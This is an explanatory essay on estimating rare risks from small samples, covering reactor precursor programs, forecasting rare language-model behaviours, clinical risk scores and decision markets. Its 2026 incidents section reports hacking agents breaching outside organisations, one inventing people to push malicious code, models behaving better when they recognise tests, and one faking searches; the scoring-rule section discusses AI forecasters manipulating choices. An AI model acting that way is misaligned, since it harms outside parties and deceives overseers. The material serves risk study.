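If nothing has happened in n independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. If the probability of an event in each trial is p, the probability of no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At any higher rate, the probability of at least one event would have been more than 95%.

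Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors and no core melts. This puts an upper limit of 1% per reactor-year on the melt rate, 200 times the Rasmussen team's estimate of one in 20,000. Lowering the limit to that estimate would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt.

The US Navy had another 2,000 reactor-years of experience. Including them would lower the limit to 0.13%, but the reviewers questioned how far naval experience applied to commercial plants. The limit depends on future trials being like past ones, and a ship's reactor differs from a power station's in size, design and crew. Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, also doubted that fault trees could ever give much confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

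In March 1979, six months after the review, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted. The accident supported the finding by Rasmussen's team that small leaks and human error were important dangers. Lewis and colleagues had already complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding.

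The accident was weaker evidence about the overall rate. If American power reactors had by then run for 500 reactor-years, a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implied a 2.5% chance of at least one. A rate of one per 2,000 implied 22%, so the accident favoured the higher rate by about nine to one. That is a good reason to raise the estimate, but one accident cannot show by how much, and the reactor differed in design from the two in the study. The accident also did not test the study's figures for deaths, because the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped.

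### Counting near misses

Near misses are much more common than accidents, so they provide more data. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979 in response to the Lewis review. Its staff search plant operators' reports and inspection records for events that involved some but not all of the steps to core damage. They place each event on an event tree and calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

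In the leak example, if the pumps fail after a leak and the operators restore cooling, the event gets a score of 10%, the chance that the operators would have failed. A fault can get a score even if no leak occurs. If inspectors find that both pumps were out of order for a month, the chance of a leak in that month was about 0.083%. Multiplying that by the operators' 10% chance of failure gives a score of roughly one in 12,000.

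To estimate the rate of core damage, analysts add up the scores and divide by the number of reactor-years. Imagine that in 500 reactor-years they find one event with a score of 1%, four with 0.1% and 30 with 0.001%. The estimate is

(1 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.001 + 30 × 0.00001) / 500 ≈ 0.000029,

or one in 35,000 reactor-years. With no core melts and no other information, the 3/n rule could say only that the rate was below one in 167.

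The worst event contributes 70% of this total, so the estimate depends heavily on one score. An actual core melt scores 1, and adding a melt to the list would raise the estimate to about one in 490. *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (Johnson and Rasmuson, 1996) developed a Bayesian version of the calculation, which combines the precursors with an earlier estimate of the rate.

Analysts can also count the same danger twice. In 10,000 reactor-years of the leak example, we would expect 100 leaks, one pump failure after a leak and 0.1 core melts. Scoring every leak at 0.1% gives the correct total of 0.1. So does scoring only the leak in which the pumps failed, at 10%. But scoring that leak at 10% and the other 99 at 0.1% gives 0.199, almost twice the correct total, because the 0.1% already includes the chance that the pumps fail.

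Another objection is that the scores come from the same kind of event tree that the near misses are supposed to check. If the tree leaves out a route to core damage, an event on that route will score too low or not appear at all. Analysts can't solve this by imagining every further failure. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* points out, any event would be a precursor if the NRC combined it with a ruptured reactor vessel. A surprising near miss can still reveal a missing branch, as a fire might if the tree contained only leaks. The NRC lists "partial validation" of its risk assessments among the programme's aims, which seems a fair description.

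Plants also change after each discovery. By 1978 engineers had already dealt with the valve problem that contributed most to the core-melt estimate for one of Rasmussen's two reactors. If engineers fixed the 1% fault in the example at every plant, analysts could remove it, and the estimate would fall to one in 116,000. But if analysts removed every fault once it was fixed, they would end up estimating almost no risk, even though inspectors keep finding new faults. The original estimate is fair for the past, but the reduced one assumes that no faults remain to be found, so the actual risk probably lies between them.

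New faults kept appearing. An older annual report by the NRC lists 138 precursors in a decade. As of that report, the latest significant precursor was from 2002, when inspectors found that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

### The AI incidents of 2026

Several AI incidents in 2026 look like precursors to worse ones. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

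The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a more detailed count. It describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

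Ten of the 122 runs (8%) included unsanctioned actions, but the rate varied widely by model. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs combined, so the 3/n rule would put their combined rate below about 7%.

Even these figures depend on the runs being independent, which they were not. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

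It is unclear what to count in the Hugging Face intrusion. Seven hundred agents out of 1,200 would be a rate of 58%, but the agents were exchanging messages, so it makes more sense to treat the episode as one failure in one test. Calculating a rate then requires the number of similar tests in which nothing happened. Anthropic's three breaches, for example, would be a rate of 10% in 30 comparable tests but 0.01% in 30,000. The NRC can use reactor-years as a common unit, but AI developers could count tests, agents, hours of work or actions taken, and each would give a different rate.

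A precursor estimate also depends on the chance of escalation. Suppose the attempt to plant code was the only serious event in AISI's 122 runs. If it had a 10% chance of getting past the maintainer and then a 5% chance of causing serious damage, the estimate would be one serious accident in about 24,000 runs. If both chances were 50%, it would be one in about 490. AISI says the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases, which suggests that the chances were not tiny but is not enough to estimate them.

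Researchers could measure some of these steps. For example, they could submit harmless code with hidden faults to software projects that have consented, and record how often maintainers accept it. They would also have to agree on what counts as the final accident. Core damage has an accepted definition, but "serious damage" from an AI agent could mean a stolen password or a failed power grid.

Incident counts also depend on detection. AISI discovered the activity because its general security monitoring detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent that had not used Tor might have escaped notice. AISI is now checking past tests for similar behaviour, which may add incidents but will also add uneventful runs to compare them with. Better monitoring may account for part of any rise in the count over the next few years. AISI is also restricting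 internet access in its hacking tests, so its figure of ten in 122 is already out of date as a forecast of the next test, much as a repair changes a reactor's risk of an accident.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Developers can test an AI model far more often than engineers can test a reactor, but the public will use the model even more often. If a model answers 1,000 test queries without doing harm, the 3/n rule puts the rate of harmful answers below 0.3%. That would still allow up to three million harmful answers in a billion.

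Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on the thousandth try. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, and study how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases.

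Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of a few standard patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

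ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that the highest score to expect among n queries rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

ψ(n) = c + d × ln n.

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. For example, suppose the riskiest query in a typical hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in a thousand has one in 10,000. The line then gives these forecasts:

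| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous substances. They measured how likely several Claude models were to respond with one particular harmful text. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, and the figure was 72% over a wider range of sample sizes. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

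Measuring the probability of one fixed text takes little compute, but a model can give the same dangerous advice in many other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. None of the tests reached the billions of queries that a popular model receives.

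Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way to measure how often real answers are harmful. They alter a copy of the model to make it less safe, collect its answers, and give each one a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered copy. If 50 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and each is a thousand times less likely under the original, the estimate for the original is

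50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001.

Ordinary sampling would take about 10,000 answers, on average, to produce one harmful answer. The method matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, but it requires access to the model's parameters.

OpenAI has tried forecasting how often its models will misbehave in actual use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They compared these rates with the rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, though they did better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

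The largest error was in forecasting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues had forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They blame differences between the simulation and the real system. They also warn that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. The chance of seeing even one case would be about 10%.

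### When users and models adapt

All these methods assume that the test queries resemble later ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found that estimates of rare behaviour varied substantially with the set of prompts, and they warn against treating their figures as rates in real use. Small changes in wording can also change an estimate substantially. Angell and colleagues asked Phi-4, a Microsoft model, how to spread xenophobic attitudes, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer at less than one in a million. They also tried 25 ordinary rewordings, and the chance was 19% for the one most likely to produce a harmful answer.

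People who want harmful answers will look for such wordings and share them. If a query works 1% of the time and turns up once in 10,000 ordinary queries, it should produce an average of only 0.01 harmful answers per 10,000 queries. If someone posts it on a forum and 5,000 people copy it, they should get about 50. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study attackers who adapt, and the straight line cannot account for them because it describes random draws from a fixed collection of queries.

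New training or a new tool can also alter every elicitation probability, so a line fitted to the old version of a model may not apply to the new one. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, in which case even the ten highest scores will be too low. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Using real conversations reduces this problem, but agents that work with live systems are harder to simulate.

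A developer who sees an alarming forecast will probably retrain the model before release, which makes the forecast self-defeating. But the developer can keep a copy of the old model and run it privately on the queries that users later send, which nobody can do with a reactor after modifying it. If the old model gives harmful answers about as often as the forecast implied, the forecast was sound and the retraining prevented the harm. The comparison would be fairest soon after release, before users adapt their queries to the new model and stop trying ones that would have worked on the old model.

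## Clinical risk scores and decision markets

Hospitals use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and the treatment then changes the outcomes that would show whether the scores were right. A doctor can't find out what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment, whereas a developer can rerun an old AI model on new queries.

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of their programs learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate was below average. Without hospital care, they would have been at much higher risk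 than other patients.

The low figure for asthma was an accurate forecast because it averaged over the care doctors normally gave. But the researchers needed a conditional forecast of what would happen if a patient went home. A hospital that confused the two might have sent home the patients who most needed care. A health insurer wants to know what will happen under the usual care. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) points out that a model with this pattern is good for an insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

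The researchers noticed the mistake because they could read that program's rules. Their most accurate models were neural networks, which they couldn't read. On one set of patients, the neural network had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random patient who survives, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers still chose logistic regression, because they didn't know what other dangerous patterns the neural network had learned. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one number.

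Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on data from 14,199 of these patients and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because patients with those conditions, too, received earlier or more intensive care. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, since those patients received the same kind of care.

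### Why a useful score can look wrong

The pneumonia researchers had to deal with treatment that came before the score, but treatment that comes after a score can also cause problems, by making a good score look bad. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure. The doctors give fluids and drugs, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. Anyone who compares the warnings with the outcomes will think the model overestimates the risk.

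Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published hospital model. They altered patient records as if doctors had treated more of the patients the model flagged and prevented some of the bad outcomes. The more outcomes the doctors prevented, the lower the model's measured AUC fell, although its predictions had not changed. A hospital that took the lower AUC to mean the model had got worse might stop using a model that was saving lives.

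Ansari and colleagues propose adding prevented outcomes back into the count. Suppose a model flags 100 patients and 20 of them have a heart attack, so only 20% of the warnings seem to have been right. If the extra treatment prevented heart attacks in another 30, the correct figure is 50%, because 50 patients would have had one without the model.

The hospital has to get the figure of 30 from a separate estimate of how well the treatment works. That estimate may be wrong if treated and untreated patients differed in unrecorded ways. The method also assumes that the model affects treatment only through its warnings. If low scores also make doctors less careful, patients without warnings may do worse than they would have without the model.

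### Why an accurate score can do harm

A score can also seem to work well because using it harms patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. It treats only those whom a model expects to live longest, which excludes patients with fast-growing tumours because they usually die sooner. But these tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who would benefit most.

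Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and that radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Alive after six months, everyone treated | Alive after six months, only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 20 deaths within six months, and the model's AUC improves. The model had predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse, and losing treatment made the difference larger. Fybish and Susnjak give a starker example, in which doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts that the patient will die.

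A calibration check would have flagged a problem here, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers check calibration much less often than AUC.

They also prove that if a score is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has done nothing to improve treatment. The same figures can stay correct only if doctors treat patients as before, or change treatment only where it makes no difference. Such a score could still help a hospital plan how many beds it needs. The result doesn't rule out a useful forecast that is correct only after publication, such as the self-consistent 24% in the first section.

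A change in AUC can mean harm or benefit, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

| Treated before | Treated with the score | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

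The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. The bottom row covers a new preventive treatment for people at high risk. If the treatment works, their outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUC falls. The table applies only when the score uses one yes-or-no characteristic and the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals are more complicated, so the table is more useful as a warning against relying on AUC than as a way to judge a particular score.

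In an earlier version of the paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) recommend a trial that randomly chooses which doctors or other caregivers can see the score. If the patients of those with access do better, using the score helped. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a score is less reliable, because other things may have changed at the same time. The randomized trial measures the benefit of using the score but doesn't show whether the score's figures are accurate.

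### Checking a forecast for untreated patients

To check those figures, a hospital can compare the forecasts for untreated patients with what happened to the patients who really went untreated. These patients may not be typical, so statisticians give some of them more weight than others. If n is the number of patients, Yᵢ is 1 if patient i died and 0 if not, and qᵢ is the probability that a patient like i would go untreated, the estimated death rate without treatment is

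(1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ / qᵢ),

where the sum covers only the untreated patients. This is called inverse-probability weighting. If one patient in five of some kind goes untreated, each of those who do stands for five patients.

Suppose a score gives 100 patients a 50% risk of death without treatment. Doctors treat 80 of them, and eight die. Of the 20 untreated patients, ten die. Overall, 18% have died, so the score seems to have exaggerated the risk almost threefold. But each untreated patient has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the estimated death rate without treatment is

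(10 × 5) / 100 = 50%.

If the doctors chose at random which patients in the group to treat, the score was right. But ten deaths among 20 patients is weak evidence, compatible with any true death rate from about 27% to 73%.

Doctors rarely choose at random which patients to treat. Suppose a score gives each of 1,000 patients a 50% risk of death without treatment. Half are severely ill, with a risk of 70%, and half are mildly ill, with a risk of 30%, so the score is right on average. Doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 70% of the mild ones.

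| | Untreated patients | Deaths among them | Weight | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50 | 35 | 10 | 350 |
| Mild | 150 | 45 | 3.33 | 150 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | | 500 |

Without separate weights, the death rate among untreated patients is 80 in 200, or 40%, which makes the score seem too high. Separate weights raise the estimate to 500 in 1,000, or 50%. But this works only if the hospital recorded how ill the patients were. If doctors judged that by looking at them and wrote nothing down, nobody can calculate the weights.

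The method therefore assumes that treated and untreated patients who look the same in the records had the same underlying risk. It also assumes that the estimated probabilities are right, that "untreated" means the same thing in the records as in the forecast, and that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated.

This last condition fails if doctors treat everyone. Then q is zero, there are no untreated patients to count, and the data can't show whether the score was right. The method is almost useless even if doctors treat 99 patients out of 100. The remaining patient has a weight of 100, so the estimated death rate is either zero or 100%. Treatment thresholds cause the same problem, because a hospital that treats everyone with a score above 40% can check only scores of 40% or lower.

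*Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) extends the method to patients who may start treatment later. It follows each patient until treatment begins, then drops the patient from the calculation. Patients who stay untreated count more in the calculation after each visit. A patient who stays untreated through two visits, with an 80% chance of doing so at the first and a 50% chance at the second, gets a weight of 1/(0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5. The same weights can correct the Brier score and measures of how well a model ranks patients.

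Keogh and van Geloven tested their method on simulated patients, so they knew what would have happened to each one without treatment. The method gave the right answer when its assumptions held. An unweighted analysis of only the untreated patients made a correct model seem badly calibrated. When the researchers broke the assumptions, the weighted results were also biased, but less than the unweighted ones in 58 of 64 comparisons.

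They also tried the method on 43,190 people who joined the waiting list for a liver transplant in the United States. Their models put the average three-year risk of dying or becoming too ill to stay on the list at 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The weighted outcomes were close to both figures. The models were much better at ranking patients by their risk without a transplant than by their risk with one. They correctly predicted which of two patients would die or leave the list first about 75% of the time without a transplant and 56% of the time with one, where guessing would give 50%. The models could therefore help doctors decide who most urgently needs a liver, but they are of little use for predicting who will do well after receiving one.

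Other researchers could not use the method. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that the data in its example didn't support two of the method's assumptions. Its main checks assumed the estimated treatment effects were correct, so they could not fully test the predictions that relied on those estimates.

### Betting on each policy

Decision markets are meant to produce conditional forecasts before anyone chooses a policy. The economist Robin Hanson has long proposed that governments use them. Suppose a government is considering licences for powerful AI models. In one market, traders bet on whether there will be a major AI-assisted cyberattack next year if the government introduces licences. In another, they bet on whether there will be one if it doesn't. A contract that pays $1 if the attack happens might cost 20 cents, which implies a 20% risk.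 Once the government decides, the organisers cancel the bets on the policy it rejected and return the money.

Traders make or lose money only if the government chooses the policy they bet on, so they have to consider why it might choose that policy. The difference between the two prices, which is supposed to show the effect of licences, can therefore also reflect what led to the government's choice. The pneumonia model made asthma look protective for a similar reason.

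Suppose AI models are equally likely to be very dangerous or fairly safe. Licences halve the risk of an attack, from 40% to 20% if the models are dangerous and from 10% to 5% if they are safe. Officials have secret test results, and they introduce licences in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. If traders know all this except the test results, the right prices in cents are

with licences: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5

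without licences: 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 13.

Licences seem to make an attack more likely, even though they halve the risk. If the government had decided at random whether to introduce licences, the prices would have been 12.5 cents with them and 25 cents without. The traders have correctly priced the risk in the cases where the government introduces licences, but officials wanted to know how licences would change the risk.

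Defenders of decision markets reply that this problem arises only when the people deciding know something that traders don't. If officials published the test results before trading ended, the prices for dangerous models would be 20 cents with licences and 40 cents without. The government could also let officials trade, so that the prices would reflect what they know. Or it could promise to choose whichever policy has the lower price, so that officials couldn't base the choice on reasons hidden from traders.

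This reply is good for decisions based on public information but weaker for AI security, where publishing test results might help attackers, and officials who could bet on an attack might profit from failing to prevent it. Promising to follow the prices doesn't completely solve the problem either. The prices depend on what other traders know, so the choice of a policy may still reveal something about the danger.

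Another solution is to make a small share of decisions by lottery and cancel all bets on the rest. Traders would then have no reason to think about the government's motives, because their bets would count only if a lottery made the decision. In the licence example, the prices would be 12.5 and 25 cents. But a government would need many similar decisions, and it would have to accept the result of each lottery.

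### When lying about a policy pays

Even if nobody has secret information, forecasters may have a reason to lie. Suppose policy A carries a 50% risk of disaster and policy B carries a 90% risk. The government will choose whichever seems safer, and it scores the forecaster only on the policy it chooses. An honest forecast of probability p has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p), so the forecaster expects

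0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under A and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under B.

The forecaster would therefore prefer B. If the forecaster honestly puts the risk of disaster at 90% under B but falsely puts it at 95% under A, the government will choose B. The forecaster gets the lower loss, and nobody ever tests the 95%. The forecaster's record looks excellent, but the lie has raised the risk of disaster by 40 percentage points.

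Traders in a decision market face a similar temptation. A trader who knows more than others about policy B can profit from that knowledge only if the government chooses B. She can bet heavily on a disaster under A to make A look dangerous, and if the government then chooses B, she gets all that money back.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) is mainly about AI systems that make such forecasts. An AI system trained to predict accurately might learn to steer people towards whatever is easiest to predict, which could be something terrible. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that when a single forecaster advises someone who always chooses the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the person will choose the best one. Boeken and colleagues prove a related result for a wider range of situations, in which ordinary scoring rules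 can even reward a false forecast about the policy that people choose.

### Randomising and weighting the scores

In 2011, Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses the same weights as the hospital example. The government sometimes chooses a policy at random and divides the forecaster's loss by the probability it had of choosing that policy.

Suppose it chooses the policy that looks safer 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The false 95% for policy A now carries a risk for the forecaster, because the government may choose A anyway. In that case the expected loss is (0.95 − 0.5)² + 0.25 ≈ 0.45. The forecaster's overall expected losses are:

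| | Honest forecast | False forecast for A |
|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| With weights | 0.34 | 0.54 |

Randomising alone doesn't make honesty the best strategy, because the lie still makes the government choose B most of the time. The weights correct for this. If the government had a probability of 0.1 of choosing A and does choose it, the forecaster's loss is multiplied by ten. The expected total is then always the loss for A plus the loss for B, however the forecaster influences the decision, so the forecaster does best by being honest about both.

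Randomising this way means the government chooses the more dangerous policy 10% of the time, which raises the average risk of disaster from 50% to 54%. It could choose that policy only 1% of the time, but it would then have to multiply the losses in those cases by 100. A forecaster's score would then depend mostly on a few unlucky cases, and it would take many decisions to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Hudson also doubts that people can commit to choosing a very bad option, or always know the exact probabilities of their choices.

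### Rewarding good outcomes or accuracy alone

The government could instead pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out. If it pays £1 when there is no disaster, the forecaster expects 50p under policy A and 10p under policy B, so wants the government to choose A. But the forecaster gets the same payment for saying that A carries a 50% risk or a 20% risk, as long as A looks safer than B, so the government would choose the right policy without learning how dangerous it is.

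Boeken and colleagues show how to add a reward for accuracy. The reward must be smaller than the difference in expected value between the policies, which is 40p here. If the forecaster can earn at most 30p for accuracy, they never gain by making the government choose B. Under A, the forecaster then earns the most by honestly forecasting 50%. They can still exaggerate the danger of B without losing anything.

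This remedy requires the government to put a value on every outcome. That is simple if it cares only about whether a disaster happens, but AI policies also affect jobs, privacy and medical research, and people disagree about how much each matters. The government must also know roughly how much the policies differ before it asks for the forecasts. Payment by results may also reward or punish the forecaster for luck.

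Boeken and colleagues offer a different solution that doesn't require anyone to value the outcomes. The expected Brier loss is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), where f is the forecast. The forecaster prefers B only because the second term is smaller for B. If the government could score the first term alone, an honest forecaster would expect zero loss under either policy, and so would have no reason to prefer one.

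The government doesn't know p, but it can estimate the first term if it applies the same policy many times. If a disaster happens in a share p̂ of n cases, the estimate is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The subtraction allows for chance differences between p̂ and p. For example, if a forecaster gives a 50% risk and 12 of 20 trials of a safeguard fail, the estimated loss is 0.01 − 0.24/19 ≈ −0.003. The estimate has to be negative sometimes if it is to average zero for an honest forecaster. For the same trials, a forecast of 90% would have an estimated loss of about 0.08.

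With only two cases, the estimate is still correct on average but very uncertain. It can't be used for a one-time decision. It also removes the reward for lying about the rejected policy, but it doesn't penalize lies or careless forecasts about that policy.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more forecasters and score each one against the others. With two forecasters, each one's loss is their own Brier loss minus the other's. If both are honest, both expect a Brier loss of 0.25 under A and 0.09 under B, so the expected difference is zero either way. Neither gains by steering the government towards B, because the easier question lowers both forecasters' expected Brier losses equally.

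Suppose one forecaster falsely gives A a 95% chance and the other honestly gives it 50%. Hudson's main proof assumes that the government believes the more favourable forecast for each policy, so it would choose A. The liar would then expect to lose, with a penalty of 0.45 against the honest forecaster's 0.25. Hudson proves that when all forecasters pursue their best possible score, the government chooses the best policy and receives an honest forecast of it. Among scoring rules that treat all forecasters and outcomes alike, only competitive rules like this one can achieve that result.

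Hudson tested the idea by training small neural networks to predict the results of eight possible actions. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to influence which action was chosen. They became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decisions stopped improving. Competitive training prevented this and corrected networks that had already learned to manipulate the choice.

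These were artificial problems, and the proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In reality, one forecaster may know something the others don't. A government may also be unwilling to believe the more favourable of two experts' forecasts about a catastrophe. With exactly two forecasters, it can use their average instead, and the proof still holds for many kinds of preferences. But competition for a score won't restrain forecasters who care more about the decision. Two experts who both work for an AI company might each accept a bad score to avoid a costly regulation.

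### Which AI decisions could be randomised

AI companies make many small decisions that they could randomise. For example, a company might score accounts by how likely they are to send spam, and block those with high scores. If it blocks every such account, it can't find out how many would have sent spam. Suppose it flags 10,000 accounts, blocks 95% of them at random and only monitors the other 500. If 50 of those send spam, the estimate for all 10,000 is

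50 / 0.05 = 1,000,

or 10% of the accounts. The company set the 5% itself, so it doesn't have to guess the weights, as a hospital does.

People who lose one account may open another, so blocking some accounts could increase spam from the rest. The company could reduce this problem by randomising whole organisations or countries instead of single accounts. Users might also behave better if they knew the company was monitoring them, in which case the estimate would be too low for unmonitored accounts.

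The best time to randomise is when a safeguard is new. Ansari and colleagues note that once doctors rely on a model's predictions, withholding them from randomly chosen patients becomes harder to justify. A company that can't give everyone a new safeguard at once could choose at random who gets it first, without removing protection from anyone.

No company should randomly switch off the safeguards that stop people from getting help with biological weapons, because the harm could be far worse than spam. A company could instead give every account one strong safeguard and randomly assign some accounts a second, such as human review of suspicious conversations. This would show how much the second safeguard helps, but not how dangerous the model would be without either.

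Some decisions are too large to randomise. A developer can't withdraw a model's parameters after publishing them, and a government can't introduce an international pause in half the world and expect the other half to be unaffected. If forecaster A in the first section is right, a government that left out the controls at random 10% of the time to test a forecast would raise the average risk of catastrophe from 5% to 10.5%. A single decision would also give it only one outcome to learn from.

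Competition between forecasters doesn't require randomising, so it may be the most practical remedy for such decisions. It gives forecasters a reason to be honest about what would happen under the policy that the government is likely to choose. But if the government is certain to impose controls, forecasters can be careless about what would happen without them.
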